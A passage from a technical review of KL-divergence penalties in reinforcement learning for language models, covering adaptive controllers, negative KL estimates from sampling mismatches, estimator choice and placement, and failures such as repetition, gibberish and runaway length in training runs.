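Finally, the KL penalty may not pull the policy back toward the reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that some ways of using a correct KL estimate produce a biased gradient, which can make training unstable or cause it to collapse. In the extreme case, the logged KL is correct but the penalty's average gradient is zero, so raising $\beta$ adds noise without lowering the KL.

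### The adaptive KL controller

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target for the KL and let the program adjust $\beta$:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

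The targets were 10 nats for continuations with positive sentiment and 6 for vivid descriptions. If the target is 6 and the measured value is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The clip reduces it to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. That is the largest increase allowed, so doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 adjustments. The controller can correct slow drift over a long run but does little against a blow-up that happens within 20 steps.

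An adaptive KL controller can also overshoot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) ran PPO with a controller that started at $\beta=0.05$. Partway through, the reward began to fall because the policy had moved so far that the KL term dominated the objective. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward than the paper's own method, but at a much higher KL. The multi-style experiments also used an adaptive controller, with starting values of 0.2 to 0.4, and still needed their rule for discarding runs with a KL above 20.

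Lambert describes the controller as largely obsolete. Developers went back to a small fixed $\beta$ or dropped the penalty, and Hugging Face removed the controller from its training library in a rewrite. It is still useful to know about when reading older code, particularly because it mishandles negative KL estimates. A negative estimate means the measurement is broken, but the formula treats it as far below target and lowers $\beta$.

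### Why a negative KL estimate is a warning

The true KL cannot be negative. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average:

$$-\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right]\le\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right]\le\log 1=0.$$

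An estimate from a finite batch can still dip below zero by chance, especially early on, when the true value is close to zero. A persistently negative average needs another explanation. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out, the sample average equals the KL only if the samples come from the policy in training. If they come from some other distribution $\mu$, the average log-ratio is

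$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is negative whenever the reference model assigns the samples a higher probability than the policy does, which ordinary generator settings can cause. Each row in the examples below covers one token position, and "rest" stands for many individually unlikely tokens.

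| Generator setting | Reference model | Policy | True KL | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, k = 2 | A 50%, B 30%, rest 20% | A 30%, B 20%, rest 50% | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| Temperature 0.5, scored at 1 | A 90%, B 10% | A 80%, B 20% | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| End token barred | end 1%, rest 99% | end 50%, rest 50% | 1.61 | −0.68 |

Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most likely tokens. In the first row, the generator samples only A or B, and the policy gives both a lower probability than the reference model does. Every sample therefore has a negative log-ratio, and the tokens with positive log-ratios are never sampled.

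Temperature divides the logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) before sampling, and a value below 1 favours the most likely tokens. If the trainer then scores those samples at temperature 1, its estimate of the policy's drift from the reference model is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a lower temperature for better text, so they built the division into the initial model, which made sampling and scoring use the same probabilities.

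The last row arises when a generator enforces a minimum response length by blocking the end token. The policy can then move probability onto the blocked token, which gives every token that does appear a lower probability than under the reference model and pushes the estimate down. The FAQ instead describes the policy putting a very low probability on the end token, but that would push the estimate up.

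Padding causes a related error. Programs pad short responses so that all rows in a batch are equally long, but the policy never chose the padding tokens. If the program doesn't exclude them, 300 padding positions with a log-ratio of −0.05 each subtract 15 nats from the estimate. Hugging Face recommends using the end token as padding for models that have no padding token. A program that then excludes padding by token identity also excludes the real end token of each response, so the policy gets no direct signal about when to stop.

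These errors also affect training, because a negative estimate becomes a bonus when the penalty is part of the reward. With $\beta=0.1$, the estimate in the first row of the table would add 4.7 points to the reward of a 100-token response. The policy can earn this bonus by flattening its distribution, without improving the text. The FAQ notes that exploiting this can be much easier than learning the actual task, and recommends sampling with no top-k or top-p limit and no minimum length.

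The Hugging Face forum post *Unstable PPO training* describes an extreme case. The program warned of a KL of −5,529.82 and a mean probability ratio of about $2.4\times10^{15}$, then crashed on undefined values. The user tried several fixes without success, including a minimum output length, which the FAQ warns against. The post does not establish a cause, but a ratio so far from 1 suggests that the program was computing or storing the probabilities incorrectly.

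The usual check at the first step cannot detect a sampling mismatch, because the policy and the reference model are still identical and every log-ratio is zero however the generator chose the tokens. Comparing two entropy figures works from the start. If the samples come from the policy, the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the sampled tokens matches the entropy computed from the full distribution. In the temperature example, the two values are 0.30 and 0.50. The sign of the KL also cannot reveal a mismatch in runs that log the k3 estimator, which is never negative, so the plain average log-ratio is worth plotting separately.

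### How reward leads to nonsense

A policy can drift far from the reference model and still write good prose. Two examples from Ziegler and colleagues' paper show that drift and gibberish are separate problems. When they trained a model to maximise a sentiment classifier's score with no KL penalty, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and both of the continuations they printed began with the same words. In another run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the KL penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. Overnight, with nobody watching, the model wrote fluent text of exactly the kind that labellers had been told to rate lowest. The penalty kept the text fluent while the reward shaped its content, so readable samples do not prove that the reward is right.

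The classifier in the first episode was trained on Amazon reviews, none of which resembled those strings. Random nonsense would probably score badly, but RL moves the policy towards whichever texts the scorer overrates, and the scorer is least reliable on texts unlike its training data.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tracked this process in a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with PPO. The reward rose and the loss converged, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better, a failure the paper calls pattern collapse. The measurements that revealed it were the KL to the reference, response length and perplexity, which is the exponential of the average $-\log\pi_\theta$ per token. Collapsed models wrote longer responses with lower perplexity. Normalising and clipping the reward kept training stable for a time, but the same trends continued. Only a penalty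 on KL or entropy kept it stable for long.

Low perplexity may seem odd for bad text, but it measures only how predictable the text is to the policy that wrote it. Scoring the same text with the reference model gives a second perplexity, and the average KL per token is the difference between the two logarithms:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\log\mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{ref}}-\log\mathrm{PPL}_{\theta}.$$

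This split helps interpret a rising KL. Suppose KL rises from 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token. If the reference term stays at 0.5 while the policy term falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the policy is writing ordinary text with more certainty. If the policy term stays at 0.4 while the reference term rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the policy is writing stranger text, which is less likely under the reference model. Gibberish should produce the second pattern, but a new and useful style of reasoning can too.

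Verifiable rewards remove the learned judge, but checking only the final answer does not constrain the rest of the response. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model by GRPO on one harmful example that gave high reward to bare final answers. The mean response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 by step 58, mostly within the first 20 steps. Accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks fell afterward, so the drop in length was the earlier warning in this run. Because the example was chosen deliberately to cause harm, the result shows that this failure is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

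A rising reward can hide such damage for a long time. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an account of failures in small training runs, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When Verma sees that pattern, he first checks the separate components of the reward and audits the model's behavior.

### Rare tokens from the tail

Gibberish can also start without any flaw in the scorer. A modern vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, most of them absurd at any given position. If 100,000 of them each have a probability of one in a billion, the generator picks one of them about every 10,000 tokens, or roughly once per response in a run with long reasoning.

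If a response contains a stray token but still reaches the right answer, GRPO gives that token the same positive advantage as every other token in the response. The update to the stray token's logit is also large, because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This derivative is nearly 1 for a rare token but only 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99%. Rewards and penalties for a harmless stray token would cancel out over many occurrences, but a particular rare token may appear only once in thousands of responses, and one appearance in a correct response is enough to make it more likely.

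One remedy is min-p sampling, which excludes every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the most likely token's probability. Li, Xu and colleagues (*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, 2025) use $\rho=e^{-13}$, or about 2.3 in a million. If the most likely token has a probability of 50%, the generator drops every token with a probability below about 1 in 900,000. They aim to remove the tokens on which the trainer and generator can disagree most, and they report stable training on mathematical reasoning.

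Min-p sampling brings back the problem from the table above if only the generator uses it, because the generator then samples from a truncated distribution while the trainer scores the full policy. Li and colleagues solve this by applying the same rule in the trainer. Both the generator and the trainer rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and a token outside the trainer's permitted set gets a ratio of zero.

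How much to prune is less settled. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) argues that some unlikely tokens, such as "Wait", open useful new lines of reasoning, and uses a min-p threshold to separate them from noise. In its case study of one response, the threshold kept "Then" and "Wait" but discarded "We", "also" and "that". Since these discarded tokens are normal English words, a threshold at that level can't reliably identify gibberish. A threshold as low as Li and colleagues' is much less likely to remove useful words.

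Stability also depends on which tokens supply the gradient. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) trained on only 20% of the tokens in each response. A random 20% worked almost as well as using all of them, with a mean accuracy of 42.6 against 43.6. When the 20% were tokens with high attention entropy, where the model spreads its attention widely over the earlier text, 5 of 8 runs collapsed. In those runs, responses became very short, their length fluctuated, or the reasoning degenerated. Training on tokens with low attention entropy was stable but levelled off earlier than training on all tokens.

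### Repetition, mixed languages and runaway length

Within a single response, each repeat of a phrase usually makes the next one more likely. Randomness in sampling can break the loop, but a policy with low entropy has little of it. If a 20-token loop has a 5% chance of ending on each pass, it lasts 400 tokens on average. If the chance is 0.1%, it lasts 20,000 tokens on average, close to DAPO's limit for a whole response.

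*SWE-OPD* (2026) shows the pattern in on-policy distillation, a related method in which a student model writes the text and a teacher model's probabilities replace the reward. A reverse-KL loss had improved a Qwen student, but with the same loss GLM-4.5-Air fell into severe repetition. Its entropy rose at first, then dropped sharply as repetition spread, while the loss kept improving overall. A second loss function produced no repetition in the same setting.

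Repetition is easy to measure by counting n-grams, sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens:

$$\mathrm{rep}_n=1-\frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

A 1,000-token response made of one 50-token passage repeated 20 times has 991 10-grams, of which 50 are distinct, so $\mathrm{rep}_{10}$ is 0.95. Correct code and algebra also contain repetition, so the value at the start of training is a better baseline than zero. Likelihood under the reference model detects loops poorly, because the reference model also tends to assign high probability to a loop continuing.

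Some projects use such counts to filter data. *JT-DA* (2025), on models that analyse tables, removes reasoning traces with more than 20 repeated 10-grams. *Minerva* (2026), on models for cyber threat intelligence, filters the traces that the model will later learn from. It looks for repeated n-grams, repeated windows of text and near-duplicate sentences in responses of at least 30 tokens. It also rejects reasoning shorter than 100 characters, which would catch the bare answers described earlier. Practitioners can run the same checks on a sample of rollouts at every step.

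Final-answer checks also fail to penalize mixed languages. An English derivation with a Chinese word in the middle scores the same as one entirely in English if both reach the same answer, and a lucky run of such responses can make the habit more common. Counting the share of characters from an unexpected script takes almost no compute, but it can't distinguish English from French. Rewarding the model for staying in the prompt's language would discourage mixing, though it might reduce accuracy.

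Loops often continue until the token limit, so a rise in both repetition and the share of responses cut off at that limit suggests degeneration. If more responses are cut off but repetition doesn't rise, the problems may just need longer responses. A reward model that scores longer responses higher can also lengthen responses that contain no loops.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) tried three ways to limit response length in PPO: a stronger KL penalty, leaving overlong responses out of the update, and subtracting a length penalty from the score. Compared with standard PPO, responses were often much shorter, but the reward model's score was always lower. Responses were also always longer than before RL. With the second and third methods, the reward often failed to rise. Those runs predate long-form reasoning, where long responses are partly intended, so the size of the trade-off may be different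 today.

A narrower measure penalises only responses that fail to finish. Hugging Face's example command for PPO sets a penalty of 1 for a missing end token. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the required place, which on their normalised scale is one standard deviation below the reference model's average. A fixed score leaves a loophole, because the policy does better by not finishing when its expected score for finishing is below −1.

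Many of these failures are obvious from reading the output. According to the FAQ, for example, responses cut off by bad settings are very hard to spot in the metrics but easy to see in the text. If a fault affects 1% of responses, a random sample of 20 will miss it 82% of the time. It is more efficient to read the longest responses, those with the highest reward and those least likely under the reference model, along with a few random ones for comparison.

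## How should the KL penalty be estimated, and where should it be applied?

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to the reference model only if its gradient points towards that model. The gradient's direction depends on the formula used to estimate KL from sampled tokens, and on whether the program adds the estimate to the loss (*KL in loss*) or subtracts it from the reward (*KL in reward*). One combination of formula and placement can push the policy further from the reference model.

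### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between two models depends on their order. The usual objective uses *reverse* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is an average over the policy's samples. *Forward* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, is an average over the reference model's samples.

If the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50% and the policy cuts the second to 0.1%, the reverse KL is 0.685 nats and the forward KL is 2.76 nats. As the second answer's probability approaches zero, the reverse KL never exceeds $\log 2\approx 0.693$, but the forward KL grows without limit. A reverse-KL penalty therefore limits the total penalty for dropping a bad answer, while a forward-KL penalty increasingly discourages further reductions in its probability.

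The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" are not used consistently across papers. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *A Comedy of Estimators* use them as above. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ the reverse KL, because it reverses the divergence they want to minimise. It is therefore safer to identify the divergence by the order of the two models in the formula than by its name.

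### Three estimates of the same number

For one sampled token, let $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators of the reverse KL:

$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u.$$

The simplest estimator is k1, the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a token and the reference model's. It is unbiased because the KL is defined as the average of this log-ratio over the policy's samples. It is also noisy, because it is negative for every token to which the policy assigns a lower probability than the reference model does.

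Squaring removes the negative values, so k2 has lower variance, but its average is not exactly the KL. The third estimator, k3, adds $u-1$ to k1. Under the policy, $u$ averages 1, for the same reason that the mean probability ratio is 1, so the added term averages zero and the average of k3 is still exactly the KL. Because $\log u$ never exceeds $u-1$, k3 is also never negative.

Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives the bias and the standard deviation of a single sample, both as multiples of the true KL.

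| True KL | Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | k1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.005 | k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 |
| 0.005 | k3 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | k1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | k2 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | k3 | 0 | 1.7 |

At the smaller divergence, k1 needs about 200 times as many samples as k3 for the same precision, but most of k3's advantage is gone at the larger one. Schulman concluded that k3 looks strictly better than k2, which is fair when the goal is to estimate the value of the KL divergence. The ranking changes when a program differentiates the estimate, which his post does not cover.

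### The two parts of the gradient

Let $K_\theta(y)$ be any of these estimates for a sampled token $y$. Its average depends on the weights $\theta$ in two ways: they set the value of the estimate for each token, and they set how often the policy samples that token. Applying the product rule, and using $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, gives

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,K_\theta(y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta K_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{through the estimate}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[K_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{through the sampling}}.$$

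In general, neither placement gives the whole gradient of the KL penalty, because the policy affects both the value of the estimate and which tokens are sampled. With KL in the loss, the training program treats the sampled tokens as fixed data and differentiates the estimate, so it misses the part of the gradient that comes from sampling. With KL in the reward, it computes only that part, because it treats the estimate as a constant and multiplies it by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, as it does with any reward.

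For k1, the gradient through the estimate is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0$. So k1 in loss has no average effect, and k1 in reward supplies the entire gradient:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

Differentiating k2 gives exactly the expression inside those brackets, so k2 has the right gradient when it is used in the loss, even though its average value is wrong.

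For k3 in loss, the gradient of one sample is $(1-u)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The 1 averages out as before, and the remainder is

$$-\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

GRPO popularized putting the k3 estimator directly in the loss. The logged value is then an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL, but the expected gradient of the k3 term is that of the forward KL, so the updates reduce the forward KL.

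### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose the policy gives token A a probability of 90% and token B 10%, while the reference model gives each 50%. The three estimators assign these values:

| | Token A | Token B | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

The true KL is 0.368. Here k2 underestimates the KL, whereas it overestimated it in Schulman's test, so its bias can have either sign. k3 also does not always have lower variance than k1. In this example, its standard deviation is 0.674, slightly above the 0.659 of k1.

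Now consider the gradient with respect to A's logit. Raising that logit changes $\log\pi_\theta(A)$ at a rate of $1-0.9=0.1$ and $\log\pi_\theta(B)$ at a rate of −0.9. The correct gradient is

$$0.9\times0.588\times0.1+0.1\times(-1.609)\times(-0.9)=0.198.$$

A positive gradient means that a higher logit for A would increase the KL, so gradient descent lowers it and moves the policy back towards 50/50. The same arithmetic for each estimator and placement gives:

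| Estimator | In loss | In reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.198 | −0.101 | 0.097 |
| k3 | 0.400 | −0.202 | 0.198 |

With k3 in the loss, the KL pull has the right direction but twice the correct strength. With k3 in the reward, it has the wrong sign. The policy already samples B too rarely, and k3 gives B a penalty of 2.391, compared with 0.143 for A. The update therefore makes B even rarer, which raises the penalty the next time B is sampled. With k1 in the reward, B instead receives a bonus of 1.609, so the update makes B more likely.

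Using the same estimate in both places restores the correct gradient for k1 and k3, because their averages equal the KL. This doesn't work for k2, which is biased, so its complete gradient is not the gradient of the KL.

When the policy is close to the reference model, k3 in the loss gives nearly the correct gradient. If the policy gives A 55% and B 45%, the KL is 0.005 nats, the correct gradient is 0.0497, and k3 in the loss gives 0.0500. k3 in the reward gives −0.0003, which is practically no penalty. A low average KL does not prove that the policy is this close throughout a run, because a few positions can still have a large KL.

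### What k3 in the loss trains towards

When the policies are further apart, the two penalties lead to different results. The optimal policy under reverse KL is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Tang and Munos give the optimum under forward KL as

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 point, and $\beta=0.1$. Treating the answer as a single choice, the reverse-KL optimum is correct 99.96% of the time and the forward-KL optimum 91.1%. The value of $\beta$ and the logged estimator are the same in both cases, so the configuration file would not reveal the difference to anyone who did not know about the gradient.

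Tang and Munos argue that the gradient k3 produces when used in the loss is incidental. The expression $-\log u+\lambda'(u-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL for any number $\lambda'$, with $\lambda'=0$ giving k1 and $\lambda'=1$ giving k3. When the expression is used in the loss, however, its average gradient is $\lambda'$ times that of the forward KL. Changing $\lambda'$ from 1 to 2 would therefore double the penalty's average gradient without changing the expected value on the KL curve.

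They consider such losses a bug. Zhang and colleagues instead treat forward and reverse KL as two legitimate designs, each with its own correct loss. Both views allow using k3 in the loss on purpose, as long as whoever tunes $\beta$ knows which divergence it weights.

### Token-level and sequence-level KL

A response is a chain of choices, and the KL of the whole response is the expected sum of the KL at each position:

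$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{seq}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

A token-level KL loss differentiates each term separately and adds up the results, so it omits the effect of early tokens on the contexts in which the policy generates later ones.

Suppose the policy and the reference model each choose A or B as the first token with probability 0.5. The two models agree completely after A, but the KL between them after B is 2 nats, so the response-level KL is 1 nat. The policy could reduce it by choosing B less often, since the gradient of the response-level KL with respect to B's logit is $0.5\times0.5\times2=0.5$. A token-level loss gives a gradient of 0 at the first position because the two models agree there.

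The full gradient charges each token for the log-ratios that come after it as well as its own:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{seq}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

With k1 in reward, the penalties add up over the response like any other reward, so a method that passes the summed reward back to each token gets this gradient. With k2 in loss, each token is penalized only for its own log-ratio. The two methods agree in the two-token example because it involves only one choice, but they differ for real responses.

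Using k3 in the loss applies a forward-KL gradient at every position, but in contexts sampled from the policy, whereas a true forward KL would use contexts from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the result is not even a partial gradient of any known sequence-level divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* warns that updates like this, which do not follow the gradient of a single objective, have no guarantee of stability near an optimum.

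The full gradient is noisy because a sum over thousands of later tokens varies a lot. Leaving out the log-ratios of earlier tokens, as in the formula above, removes almost half of the terms without adding bias. Subtracting the average KL of the other responses to the same prompt reduces the noise further.

Another option is to compute the KL exactly at each position, which avoids the sampling noise there. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses the exact KL between the two next-token distributions in each sampled context, and derives an unbiased gradient estimator from it. In the two-token example, this would return 0.368 whichever token the policy sampled. However, the method requires both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position.

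### How much the choice matters in practice

Tang and Munos first used a toy problem in which a policy chooses among 100 options and learns from four samples per update. When the only objective was to reduce the KL, it increased with k1 in the loss, because the gradient was pure noise and moved the policy at random. With k3 in the loss, the KL fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, the policy trained with k3 in the loss approached the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one.

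The results were less dramatic on a language model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and plotted reward against KL. Runs with k1 in loss had the highest KL for a given reward. Runs with k3 in loss and with the correct gradient followed similar curves, which they attribute to KL staying low throughout.

They then tested a case with a large KL, distilling a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. Here k3 in loss barely reduced the KL, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. The sequence-level gradient did better still, and reducing its variance sped up learning further. Distillation has no competing reward, so this experiment shows clearly how the gradients differ but is weaker evidence of how an ordinary RL run would turn out.

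*A Comedy of Estimators* reports the broadest test of these choices in RL training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with k1 and k3, applying each in either the loss or the reward, at $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every run used fresh samples, five responses per prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per response.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training behaviour |
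|---|---|---|
| k1 in loss | zero | unstable at some $\beta$ on Qwen, and at every $\beta$ except 0.1 on Llama |
| k3 in reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ on both models |
| k3 in loss | token-level forward KL | stable |
| k1 in reward | sequence-level reverse KL | stable, with the best final scores |

For k1 in the loss on Qwen, the paper's caption lists $\beta=0.1$ among the unstable runs, but its text lists it among the stable ones. Either way, some runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed about as well as training without a penalty. This pattern fits a penalty that adds only noise.

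k3 probably does so much harm in the reward because it can be very large. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 0.1%. Then $u=100$ and k3 is 94.4. At $\beta=0.05$, this one token subtracts 4.7 points from the reward, while a correct answer adds 1. A correct response that contains the token therefore gets a strongly negative total, and the policy learns to avoid the token. With k1, the same token would add 0.23.

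k1 in reward gave better models than k3 in loss, the other stable configuration. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen's scores were on average 6.2% higher on two mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which it had not trained on. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in the sciences. These are relative gains, so 19.1% would raise a score of 40 to about 48.

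The cause of this gap is uncertain because the methods were compared at equal $\beta$, where their penalties can differ in strength. In the two-token example, k3 in loss pulls twice as hard as k1 in reward. Both methods also scored better at lower $\beta$, so some of the advantage of k1 in reward could come from a weaker effective penalty. Matching the runs by KL, as Tang and Munos did, would separate this effect from that of the estimator and its placement. During training, the researchers measured lower forward KL with k3 in loss and lower entropy with k1 in reward, but concluded that neither difference explains the scores.

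Another experiment supports the theory more directly. The researchers trained for 150 steps at $\beta=0.1$ and compared k3 in loss with three configurations that have unbiased gradients: k1 in reward, k1 in both places and k3 in both places. All three beat k3 in loss on every evaluation. Of the three, k1 in reward was best in mathematics and k3 in both places was best on the science questions, so adding the missing half of the gradient was enough to make k3 competitive.

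A correct KL penalty can still perform worse than no penalty. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 at $\beta=0.1$ with each configuration on CodeIO, where a model must predict a program's output from its input or the reverse. Training with no penalty did best, and k1 in loss and k3 in reward tended to hurt performance. The experiment used only one value of $\beta$, so a weaker penalty might have done better.

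### Evidence for k2

*A Comedy of Estimators* leaves out k2, but *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), which trains models to answer questions with traceable evidence, replaced k3 with k2 in the GRPO loss and reports better stability and performance. This improvement is expected, but the evidence comes from a single application of one method.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares the estimators on diffusion language models. These models fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so they have no convenient next-token probabilities. The paper therefore applies the estimators to an approximate log-probability for the whole response.

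On Sudoku puzzles, training with k1 in the loss made some progress and then collapsed to zero reward, with a negative KL estimate and a growing gradient norm. With k3, the reward stagnated at a low level and the gradient norm had rare, extreme spikes. Only training with k2 was steady, and it reached the highest reward.

The spikes occur because k3 exponentiates the log-ratio, which can be large when summed over a whole response. If the models differ by 0.1 nats per token over 256 tokens, the log-ratio for the response is 25.6. Squaring and halving it gives 328, but k3 may include $e^{25.6}$, or about 130 billion. GRPO on ordinary language models computes k3 for each token separately, so the exponent in this example would be only 0.1. The Sudoku result is therefore a strong reason to avoid k3 on whole responses, but a much weaker reason to avoid it on single tokens.

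### Correcting for samples from an earlier policy

So far we have assumed that the tokens come from the current policy, but they come from an older one if the trainer makes several updates per batch or receives responses late. According to the PyTorch RL library's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 then remains non-negative but no longer estimates either KL.

In the two-token example, suppose the policy was at 80/20 when it generated the samples and has since moved to 90/10. The average of k3 over the old samples is 0.593, although the true KL is 0.368. With k3 in the loss, the gradient is 0.756, nearly four times the correct 0.198. B appears twice as often in the old samples as it would in samples from the current policy, which inflates both the average and the gradient.

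Zhang and colleagues identify the missing piece in GRPO's KL term: a weight $w=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the same probability ratio that GRPO already computes for its reward term. With it, the average over old samples becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[w\,k_3\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,k_3(y)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This holds for any weights $\theta$, so differentiating the left side gives the correct token-level gradient, provided the program also differentiates through $w$. The product rule then supplies both parts of the gradient:

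$$\nabla(w\,k_3)=w\,(1-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta+w\,k_3\nabla\log\pi_\theta=w\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

The ratio $u$ cancels and only its logarithm remains, so the result for each sample is $w$ times the gradient of k2. With a single update per batch, $w$ equals 1 but its gradient is not zero, so the correction is still useful. For the two tokens, the correction changes 0.400 to 0.198.

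*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model, adopts this weighted k3. DeepSeek was concerned about tokens to which the current policy gives a much lower probability than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model gives a token 10%, the old policy gave it 1%, and the current policy gives it 0.01%. Plain k3 multiplies the token's log-probability gradient by −999. With the weight of 0.01, the factor is −0.07. The token appears once in 100 draws from the old policy but would appear only once in 10,000 fresh draws, so the old samples produce these oversized gradients 100 times as often.

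DeepSeek says the change removes systematic errors and helps training converge stably. Its report lists the change among several stability measures and doesn't compare training with and without it, so the support for it is mainly mathematical. DeepSeek also says that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a different combination, which logs the value of k3 and trains with the gradient of k2. On fresh samples, both the logged KL and the token-level gradient are accurate. On old samples, the gradient of k2 becomes biased too, though generally less than those of k1 and k3, so this combination still needs the weight $w$.

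All of these corrections work token by token. A correct gradient for the KL of whole responses would need the product of all the token ratios, which varies enormously when a response has thousands of tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* therefore tested the four configurations on stale data without a full correction, at $\beta=0.005$. In these runs, training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with the other two configurations and with no penalty.

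### Settings in training libraries

The name of an algorithm does not determine which penalty a program applies, because libraries let users choose the estimator and the placement separately. *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the options that produce k1 in reward:

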